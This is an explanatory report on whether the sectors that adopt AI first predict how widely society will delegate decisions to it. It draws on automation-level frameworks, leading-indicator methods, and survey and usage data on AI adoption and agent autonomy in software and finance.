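# Do the Sectors That Adopt AI First Predict How Widely Society Will Delegate Decisions to It?

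## What counts as delegating a decision to AI, and what is a leading indicator?

Banks, hospitals, software companies and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions, and some also let AI systems make the decisions. For example, a clerk at one bank reads a loan application, asks an AI system how likely the applicant is to repay, and then grants or refuses the loan. At another bank, the system itself reads the application, grants the loan and releases the money, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer complains. Both banks would answer yes if a survey asked whether they use AI, but only the second has delegated the decision.

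Early sectors are the industries, professions and institutions that reach a given level of AI use, or of delegating decisions to AI, before most others do. Late sectors reach that level after most others, or never. If early sectors show where the rest are heading, a regulator or an employer could learn a good deal about the coming years from existing data. But those data will be misleading if the sectors are early because they are unusual.

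AI use means that a person or organisation uses an AI system for a task, regardless of who makes the final decision. AI delegation means that an AI system's choice takes effect without a person approving that particular choice. For example, a bank manager who sets the credit score above which the system may lend has approved a policy, but nobody has approved the loan to Mrs Jones, so the bank has delegated that lending decision. Society-wide delegation, which a forecaster would like to predict, is delegation that is common across most sectors and kinds of decision.

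### From advice to action

Several arrangements fall between those of the two banks. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, ranks such arrangements on a ten-level scale based on a list that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer then offers all the options (level 2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), carries out its suggestion if the person approves (5), or gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts (6). From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ only in whether it reports what it did afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

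For delegation the ten levels reduce to four steps.

| Step | At the bank | Level | Delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests | It recommends a loan; the clerk decides | 2 to 4 | No |
| It acts after approval | It pays out once the clerk confirms | 5 | No |
| It acts unless stopped | It pays out after an hour if the clerk has not objected | 6 | Yes |
| It acts alone | It pays out, and may or may not tell the clerk | 7 to 10 | Yes |

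The line between using AI and delegating to it falls between levels 5 and 6, because a person who doesn't object has not necessarily approved. A clerk who can veto a loan still has real power, but one who is at lunch when the hour runs out has made no choice about the loan, and the bank lends the money anyway. A harder case is a clerk who confirms four hundred recommendations a day without reading them. The clerk does approve each one, so the bank counts as using AI rather than delegating to it, even though the system decides in practice. Formal approval records will therefore understate delegation wherever people approve out of habit.

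Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also pointed out that parts of a single job can be automated to different levels. They split a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank might completely automate the collection of an applicant's records and also automate the credit score, but have a person decide whether to approve the application. Delegation concerns the last two parts, so a bank can automate a great deal of the work without delegating the decision.

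The scale sorts arrangements and should not be used as a theory of how people behave under them. In a reply to fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism that such frameworks fit poorly with what operators do in complex real systems. The scale also doesn't imply that an organisation at level 4 will move on to level 5.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

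AI "adoption" can mean how many organisations use AI, how much they use it, or how many of their decisions it makes without human approval. Suppose two banks each handle 10,000 loan applications a year. At the first, clerks consult an AI system on every application but decide every case themselves. The second lets its AI system decide 2,000 applications for small loans alone and doesn't use AI for the other 8,000. Both banks count equally as users of AI. The first uses it more, on 100% of applications compared with 20% at the second. But the second delegates more, because its system decides 20% of applications while the first bank's system decides none.

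Shares of users and shares of output differ almost as much in real data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed records of Codex, an OpenAI tool that can run commands and edit files for a user, and compared it with the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Among people with business accounts who had used either product in the previous 28 days, 17.3% had used Codex, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens, the small units of text in which such systems write. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output. A forecaster who counted only users would therefore consider Codex a niche product, even though it produced most of the output from business accounts.

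Neither number measures delegation in the sense defined above. Johnston and colleagues use "delegate" more loosely, to mean handing a task to the tool. A programmer may give Codex a day's work and then check every line before any of it reaches a customer. The researchers also don't treat the tool's ability to act as proof that it acted independently. Codex called an outside program in 60.3% of its turns and ChatGPT in 21.9%, but they consider such calls an imperfect proxy for agency because some occur in simple conversations.

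Better records of approvals would help only partly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that a system may appear to run alone even though a human reviews its output further downstream, where its maker cannot see. Missing these reviews makes delegation look more common than it is, while counting approvals that people gave without reading makes it look less common.

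### Diffusion curves and general-purpose technologies

A diffusion curve plots, over time, the share of possible adopters who have adopted something. It is often shaped like a stretched S, because a few adopt at first, then many in quick succession, and then adoption slows as the remaining candidates run out or decline to adopt. The share at which the curve levels off is its ceiling, which can be far below 100%. Each of the three quantities has its own curve, so AI use among banks could approach its ceiling while delegation has hardly begun. The curve also depends on what counts as a possible adopter. A bank that delegates every decision on small consumer loans has reached 100% if the measure is small consumer loans, but perhaps only 5% if it is all the money the bank lends. The ceiling is hard to predict from the early part of a curve, because a curve that will stop at 20% can look for years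 like one that will reach 90%.

AI is also, on most accounts, a general-purpose technology, a term that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought into use in the 1990s. Such a technology is useful in many sectors, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. These technologies rarely bring much benefit without complementary investment in skills, data, equipment and reorganisation, which takes time. Johnston and colleagues find signs of this in their own data. They argue that if only the model's ability mattered, use should look similar wherever the same model is available, and it does not. They point instead to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, and whether an organisation has people and procedures for checking the work. The argument is reasonable, although the groups they compare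 also do different kinds of work. If it is right, a sector may adopt AI early because it had already made much of the complementary investment, and its speed would then be a poor guide to sectors that have not.

### What makes a leading indicator

Economists developed leading indicators to get early warning of recessions and recoveries. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts economic statistics by when they turn relative to the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with it and define the cycle, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn after it. More generally, a leading indicator is a measure whose changes come before changes in another measure and improve forecasts of it. For AI, the candidate indicator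 is use or delegation in early sectors, and the target is delegation in late sectors or across society.

*An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) scored 122 economic series on six criteria, including reliable data, prompt publication, smooth movement and a sound economic reason for the series to matter. It also recalled the ideal leading indicator that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described in 1938, a series with half a century of history that leads every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months, and every recession by a similarly fixed interval. No series has fully met that description. Three of the tests matter most for sectors that adopt AI early.

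One requirement for a leading indicator is a consistent lead time. The Conference Board's composite index, which combines ten leading series because no single one is good enough, turned down eight to 20 months before the recessions that the handbook covers and turned up one to ten months before the recoveries. Because these lead times vary so much, the index is much less useful to a business for predicting when a recession will start than for knowing whether one is coming.

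A good leading indicator also gives few false alarms. An old rule of thumb holds that three monthly falls in a row in the index signal a recession. The Conference Board found that this rule gave four false signals between 1959 and 1999, in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Requiring four monthly falls removes two of them but detects only three of the period's six recessions. Stricter rules usually miss more real events. The Conference Board had more success with a rule that considered both the size of the fall and its breadth, requiring more than half of the ten series to be declining. By the same reasoning, a rise in delegation across several early sectors at once would be better evidence than a steep rise in one.

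The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) projected a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. No recession came, and the Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) reported that the Leading Economic Index no longer signalled one. According to Business Insider, the investment research firm Ned Davis Research blamed the index's composition, because five of its ten series covered goods and only one covered services, which the firm estimated made up roughly 85% of the economy. The firm also suspected that the pandemic had distorted the index. A measure of AI delegation that drew mostly on software companies would run the same risk, since delegation could change in those companies without changing in the rest of the economy.

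The remaining test is whether the indicator beats a forecast from the target's own past. This one is easy to overlook. AI use in two sectors can rise together for years, and the two series will then correlate strongly even if neither contains any news about the other. The remedy is to make two forecasts of the late sector and compare them:

- own past only: late(t + h) = a + b × late(t) + error
- with the early sector: late(t + h) = a + b × late(t) + c × early(t) + error

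Here t is the present month, h is the number of months ahead, and the forecaster estimates a, b and c from earlier data. In practice both equations include several past months. The forecaster then tests both forecasts on later months not used in the estimates and calculates the average squared error of each. The early sector counts as a leading indicator only if the forecast that includes it has the smaller average.

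Even the economists' best-known index has a mixed record on this test. Diebold and Rudebusch found in 1991 that it improved forecasts of industrial production when they used revised figures available years later, but not when they used the figures forecasters had at the time. *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003), by McGuckin and Ozyildirim, found that the index helped to forecast growth in a broader index of current activity up to six months ahead. McGuckin and Ozyildirim both worked at The Conference Board, which publishes the leading index. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) found nearly the opposite. The leading series helped to forecast industrial production in real time, but for the broader index, simple forecasts based on that index's own past were not significantly worse than those using the leading series. Whether an indicator works evidently depends on the exact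 target and method, and a forecaster of AI delegation should expect similar trouble.

Passing the test would not show that early sectors cause late ones to follow. Economists call the relationship Granger causality, after Clive Granger, who proposed the test in 1969, but despite the name, the test establishes only that one series helps to predict another. Marcellino (2005) observes in *Leading Indicators* that a good indicator may cause the business cycle or may simply react quickly to the same shocks. Similarly, if software companies start using a better AI model within weeks of its release and hospitals take three years, software will lead hospitals even if it has no influence on them.

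If one sector leads another only because both respond to a shared cause, the lead may still be good enough for forecasting until conditions change. It lasts only as long as both sectors respond to that cause in the same way. Financial measures predicted the US economy well in the 1980s but were of little use in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, and Marcellino considers this kind of change the biggest problem for leading indicators. Economists can notice when an indicator stops working because recessions recur, but a sector adopts a given technology only once, so forecasters have to look for repetition across many sectors or across earlier technologies.

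### Order, timing and final extent

The claim that the first sectors to adopt AI predict society-wide delegation may mean that they predict which sector will delegate decisions next, how soon it will do so, or how far delegation will eventually go.

The claim about order is the most modest, because it requires a correct ranking but no dates. Suppose that software companies are the first to let AI systems act alone, and that accountancy firms resemble them more closely than hospitals do, because their records are digital and their mistakes are easy to reverse. A forecaster might then expect accountancy to follow before medicine.

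Early adoption in some sectors can be used to predict when others will follow only if the lag is roughly constant across sectors. The business-cycle index's lead time before recessions varied by a factor of two and a half. If lags between sectors varied by the same factor, a late sector might follow after two years or after five.

A leading indicator in the economists' sense helps least with the claim about the final extent of delegation, because economists designed it to detect turning points. Johnston and colleagues come close to making a claim about final extent when they describe OpenAI's own staff, for whom Codex produced 99.8% of output tokens, as a view of what use may look like elsewhere once obstacles are minimal. They acknowledge that this workplace is unusual, because its staff know the models well and face no limit on how much they use them. Other workplaces may never resemble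 it. Some sectors may also never delegate much, and a forecaster who calculates the average lag only from sectors that eventually followed will leave them out.

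## Which industries, firms and occupations use AI most?

Researchers measure AI use far more often than delegation of decisions to AI, so a ranking of early sectors has to start with use. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25% of US businesses used AI in autumn 2026. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

These figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and contacts each group every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It asks each business whether it used AI in any of its functions during the previous two weeks. The survey covers businesses with employees, but not farms or government departments.

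### The ranking of sectors

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives rates of AI use for several sectors from the survey round that closed on 3 May 2026. The health care rate for the same round comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the bureau's data. The table's figures for professional services and manufacturing are for the end of 2025 and come from Allen's (2026) *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note.

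| Sector | Businesses using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | Spring 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | Spring 2026 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | about 33% | End of 2025 |
| Health care and social assistance | 21.9% | Spring 2026 |
| All sectors | 19.8% | Spring 2026 |
| Retail trade | about 14% | Spring 2026 |
| Manufacturing | about 12% | End of 2025 |

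The information sector was already ahead in 2023, when the U.S. Census Bureau asked a narrower question about AI use. *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported that 13.8% of businesses in the sector used AI this way, more than three times the national rate.

The order of the top three is less certain than it appears in the table. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, notes that the sector estimates have standard errors of about one to three percentage points. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for the information sector in late March 2026, and the rate was 39.7% a few weeks later. If both estimates have a standard error of three points, chance alone could easily produce that difference, but it could not plausibly produce the 26-point gap between information and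 retail.

Sectors are also broad. The information sector includes film companies, broadcasters and libraries as well as the computing and publishing firms whose rate of AI use exceeds 60%. The professional services sector includes lawyers, accountants, engineers, advertising agencies and computer services firms, which Allen could not separate in the published data. Allen also notes that the classification puts pharmaceutical companies in manufacturing and life-science research firms in professional services, so some of the likely heavy users in medicine do not count towards health care. Kent Applied found that, within health care, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A forecaster judging whether health care is early or late to adopt AI would do better to look at clinics and nursing homes separately.

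### Large firms and very small ones

Firm size matters about as much as sector. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) averaged the six survey rounds up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The rate fell steadily with firm size to 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees, then rose to 23.3% among those with one to four. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, call this pattern J-shaped. The upturn may occur because very small firms are often young, and Allen cites earlier research in which young firms were active users of AI.

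Large firms are more likely to report using AI partly because they have more teams, and a firm can answer yes if just one team uses it. Suppose that every employee, whatever the size of their firm, has an independent 1% chance of using AI in a way that the firm would report. The chance that a firm with n employees has at least one such user is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for a firm of five and 92% for a firm of 250. Real employees don't act independently, and the actual gap is much smaller, but the example shows why a higher rate among large firms need not mean that their staff use AI more.

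AI use is most common among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Bonney and colleagues found that 50% to 60% of these firms used AI in at least one business function, compared with 18% of all firms. Their figures come from extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%.

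Judging by job advertisements, even fewer firms are investing in AI skills. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 5.7% of US firms had posted at least one job mentioning AI by November 2025, and that 1% of hiring firms posted almost 90% of such advertisements that year. This measure will miss most casual use, since a firm can subscribe to a chatbot without recruiting anyone.

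### Why surveys of one country gave 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%

Allen compared three US surveys of AI at work from the last two months of 2025. Their headline figures differ by a factor of more than four.

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
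| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firms use large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firms use any kind of AI | 78% |

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and large language models are the kind that works with text.

Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, and 400 of its employees work with it, a survey of firms would find that 1% use AI. Weighting firms by their number of employees would raise the figure to about 50%, because the large firm employs about half of all workers. A survey of workers would find that about 20% use AI. All three figures would be correct, because they measure different things. Employment is nearly as concentrated in the US, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all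 firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

Allen concludes that such differences in sampling and in the unit counted are probably the main reason for the gaps, but later Census figures suggest that they explain less than he thought. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting by employment raises the share of firms using AI from 18% to 32%, still well below the 78% in the executives' survey, which also weights by employment. Weighting therefore closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap, and most of the rest must come from how the surveys asked the question, who answered it and which firms chose to reply.

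Allen discusses several of these possibilities. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture substantial use, and firms that have answered it before may still leave out minor uses. About 10% to 11% of its respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Senior executives may know more but may also feel pressure to present their firms as efficient users of AI. Early surveys found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge, which would lower the figures firms report. Allen doubts this is still a major cause, since executives now report such high rates.

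Two of the surveys also need to be compared with caution, because they report the same figure for quantities that should differ. Bonney and colleagues found that firms employing 41% of the workforce said their workers used AI for work tasks, and 41% of workers in the other survey said they used generative AI themselves. The first figure should be higher, because it counts all the employees of any firm where someone uses AI, unless every employee of those firms uses it. Either firms overlook some of their employees' use, or the survey of workers overstates it.

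Much of the use is also light. In the survey of workers, 12% had used generative AI every day in the previous week, compared with 35% who had used it at least once. Among the executives, 35% typically used AI for no more than an hour a week.

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, about twice the Census rate for the same month.

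The ranking of sectors varies less between surveys than their levels of use do. Workers in finance (63%) and professional services (62%) report the most use among the five large industries that Allen compares, and firms in the same two industries report the most in the Census survey. Allen's figures imply that roughly 40% of manufacturing workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, although only about 12% of manufacturing firms reported using AI. The rate in professional services was 2.7 times the rate in manufacturing in the survey of firms but only about 1.6 times in the survey of workers, so a forecaster could conclude that manufacturing is far behind or fairly close, depending on the survey.

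### A jump without a change in behaviour

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover use in any business function. Goldschlag shows that the national share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. That share had been growing by only about four points a year, so nearly all of the jump came from the new wording rather than from more firms using AI.

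The change did not affect all sectors equally. Allen gives the rise for each in points and in relative terms, from which the rates before and after follow:

| Sector | Old wording | New wording | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 10.6 | 47% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 | 159% |

A likely reason is that a consultancy that drafts reports with AI uses it to produce the service it sells, so it could have answered yes to either question. A furniture maker that uses AI only for advertisements and bookkeeping could answer yes only to the new one.

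Because the wording changed, the figures do not establish whether manufacturing is catching up with professional services or falling further behind. The ratio of the professional services rate to the manufacturing rate fell from 4.8 to 2.7, which suggests that manufacturing is catching up, but the gap widened from 18 to 21 percentage points, which suggests the opposite. Forecasters should therefore not join the two series, or should at least estimate the effect of the new wording separately for each sector.

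The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also changed the examples, which now include customer-service agents and forecasting. The national effect looks small so far. The rate was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to Kent Applied. In health care, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, then rose to 25.3%. The fall may be unrelated to the wording, since the rate had jumped by almost three points one round earlier.

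### Occupations

Sector averages combine very different jobs. A hospital employs surgeons, cleaners and accountants, and its accountants may use AI as much as accountants at a bank do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use by occupation and task, using four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026. They took the ten most important tasks for each worker's occupation from an official database, then asked which tasks the worker performed and which of those the worker used generative AI to help with.

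Generative AI use was highest in management and professional occupations, particularly business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. By task, it was highest for analysing data, interpreting information and writing, and lowest for manual work and for dealing directly with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but only one occupation in six had a rate above 70%, and no task did. Even in occupations that adopted AI early, then, people doing almost the same work differ in whether they use it.

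People often rank occupations by exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could affect a job given its tasks. In these results, the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in actual AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills. Occupations that used it more than predicted tended to give workers a lot of autonomy.

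The other shortcut is to infer who uses AI from chatbot conversations. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task measures based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and found no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. It is hard to tell from a conversation about improving a paragraph whether the user is a lawyer or a nurse. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task that the official database lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Lawyers and researchers edit too, but the database treats their editing as part of drafting a contract or writing up a study. Conversation records are therefore a weak basis for ranking occupations by AI use, even when they contain millions of messages.

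The Census survey leaves out public administration, and data on workers' occupations only partly make up for this. Surveys of workers can include public employees, but rankings by occupation group tax inspectors with business and finance staff and police officers with other protective services, so neither source shows the rate of AI use in a tax office or a police force. This is a serious gap because public bodies make many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as who receives a benefit.

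### Europe and Korea

The largest European comparison, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), uses older data, from interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, most of them held in the first half of 2024. Across Europe, 12% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, with national rates ranging from under 3% to about 25%. As in the United States, workers in occupations more exposed to generative AI used it more.

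Exposure predicted use more strongly among workers with a university education, abstract tasks and some say in workplace decisions, and in countries where more people regularly used computers and received training at work. The relationship was no stronger in larger workplaces. Two insurance clerks with similar jobs may therefore use AI differently because one works in a country where offices are more digital and employers train their staff. For the same reason, the insurance industry could adopt AI early in one country and late in another.

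The wide range among countries also complicates comparisons with the United States, where 26% of workers used generative AI in late 2024. Henseke cites Bick and others, who attribute most of the difference between the United States and Europe to demographics, the kinds of firms in each economy and how strongly employers encourage AI use. Executives in both places give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

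Korea appears to be ahead of both regions, although the size of its lead depends on the survey question. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% had ever used generative AI for work. That November, 41% of American workers reported using it at work. The gap is much smaller for use in the previous week, at 37.4% of the Koreans and 35.2% of the Americans, although the Korean survey took place about five months earlier.

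In Korea, as elsewhere, professional, managerial and office workers used generative AI most, while service, sales and manual workers used it much less.

### Large companies and paying customers

Yu and colleagues tried to separate serious use of AI from talk about it by studying the annual reports that large US companies in the S&P 500 must file with the securities regulator, since US law forbids materially false statements in them. They extracted every paragraph that mentioned AI and had a language model rate each company from 1 (no sign that it uses AI) to 5 (AI is central to its strategy and finances). For 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they had put AI into production and expected financial results. In the technology sector, 62% scored 4 or 5. Nearly a fifth of all companies did not mention adopting AI.

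The 21% with high scores is far below the rates of 50% or more that very large firms in leading sectors report to the Census Bureau. The Census threshold is lower, since a marketing team's use of a chatbot would be enough to count as AI use but not to score a 4. The scores also reflect selling AI as well as using it. A software company whose main products contain AI can score 5 because its revenue depends on them, regardless of how much its own staff use AI. This probably exaggerates the technology sector's lead in using AI.

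Purchases of a single product are a narrower but more concrete measure. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied organisations that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, between January 2024 and March 2026. The listed US companies among them were larger and more valuable than other listed companies, and spent more heavily on research and on sales and administration. The researchers think this suggests that early buyers had already made investments in knowledge and organisation that complement AI. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because a company counted as a non-adopter may have bought a rival's product.

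Employees in many kinds of jobs at the customer organisations used AI, but marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and early-career employees sent many more than senior ones. This is consistent with the high rates among managers in Bick and colleagues' survey, because the survey measures how many people use AI, while the company's records measure how often they use it. But the people who use AI most within a firm may have little authority to make its decisions.

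### Use rates and decisions

Technology, finance and professional services use AI more than retail and manufacturing in every one of these sources that compares them. People in analytical and managerial jobs use it more than people in manual and personal-service jobs in both the United States and Korea, and large firms use it more than smaller ones in both American surveys of businesses. The ranking of the middle sectors is much less certain. Education, for example, is in the leading group in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses national Census data, but it is not among the five large industries that Allen compares.

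None of these rankings counts decisions delegated to AI, and neither do the more detailed figures on what firms use it for. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. When workers used generative AI, they used it mostly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). An employee can use AI for all of these tasks without delegating any decisions to it.

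The Census questions closest to delegation are about tasks. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of users rely on AI only to help employees with tasks, and that 71% of the firms that replaced tasks replaced only a small number. The 66% is presumably a share of the firms that reported some effect, which would make it about 32% of all AI-using firms. The NC Department of Commerce reports from the same survey that 51.5% of AI-using firms nationally chose none of the listed effects, so the two figures would add up to more than 100% if they were shares of the same group.

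Only 10.1% of AI-using firms had replaced an employee's task with AI, while 16.1% had replaced existing software or equipment. The 10.1% does not measure the share of firms that delegate decisions to AI. A retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions has replaced a task, but an employee may still approve each description before it goes online. An insurer that replaces its old claims software with AI may let the new system pay small claims without anyone's approval, but would report only that it had replaced software.

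## Where do AI systems now decide without a person's approval?

National statistics on AI mostly count users, so evidence on delegation has to come from software companies' logs, regulators' surveys, platforms' legal filings and the rules of individual schemes. The percentages from these sources are shares of different things, such as sessions, firms or deleted posts, so they can't be compared directly. It also matters who, if anyone, can reverse a decision once it has taken effect, since a bank can unblock a card in a minute but nobody can undo a car crash.

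### Software development

Software engineers were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. For a February 2026 study, the company randomly sampled 998,481 uses of these tools from its public API, through which customers build its Claude models into their own products, and had Claude classify them. Nearly 50% were for software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for a few percent at most.

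A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. The remaining 27% of calls give only an uncertain estimate of how often AI systems made decisions alone. The estimate could be too low, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a person when it did not, but was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no one. It could also be too high, because some of the calls came from tests in which nothing real happened, and Anthropic cannot see whether people reviewed the actions later.

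Involvement is also a looser standard than approval. A programmer who tells an agent to fix a bug and then watches it work is involved, but has not approved each edit. A single decision can also take many tool calls. An agent that opens ten files, edits two and runs five tests has made 17 tool calls, though most people would say it made one change to the program. Because programming takes so many steps, it has more weight in a sample of tool calls than it would in a sample of finished jobs. The 0.8% of actions that were irreversible still amount to about 8,000 in the sample.

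Anthropic found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also bring more of the complex tasks.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides better evidence because the company can follow entire sessions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

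These users moved from approving actions to vetoing them (from level 5 to level 6 of the automation scale), which counts as delegation even if they watch the screen throughout. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, not approving every action. The rise in interruptions supports its view that experienced users are still paying attention, but doesn't show how many mistakes they miss.

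The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much individual users changed. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. If so, part of the increase reflects which users remained in the data rather than growing trust.

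Most of this delegation was brief, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases and concludes that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. These figures all come from one company and predate the stronger models released later in 2026.

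Google's figures show that AI can write most of a company's new code while people still direct or approve most of the work. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai gave the 75% figure in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, but engineers still had to approve the code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI therefore completed at most about 12% of changes without human help, and an engineer may have approved many of those as well.

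At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which reports on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. The 46% measures what agents can finish, not what OpenAI lets them decide, since a researcher can still discard the result.

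Other software firms seem to have kept human approval. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms in which agents greatly increased how much code developers produced but not how much software the firms released. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identifies human review as the bottleneck. Review can delay a release only if it happens before the release. But the extra code may also be less useful, so the result is only indirect evidence that people still decide what to release.

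Programmers who delegate work to AI can usually restore an earlier version of a program, and they can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic treats it as an open question whether other fields will follow the same path, since checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort and expertise.

### Finance

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, have asked firms about automated decisions in two recent surveys. Both produced a figure of 2% for the most autonomous systems, but the two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that nothing changed between 2024 and 2026.

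The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers the AI "use cases" of 118 firms, meaning the separate purposes for which they used AI. It found that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Read literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. The accompanying chart's caption refers to percentages of firms, but the text refers to use cases throughout.

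DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions about agents. Two per cent of those 105 firms, or about two, had agents with broad autonomy.

The share of AI that is autonomous depends on whether applications or firms are counted. Suppose that 100 firms have ten AI applications each and that 20 of the 1,000 applications are fully autonomous. The share of applications is 2%, but the share of firms with an autonomous application could be 20%, if 20 different firms own one each, or 2%, if two firms own all 20. The questions also covered different technology. In 2024 they covered AI of every kind, and the most common type was gradient boosting, a statistical method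 often used for scoring and prediction, while in 2026 they covered agents.

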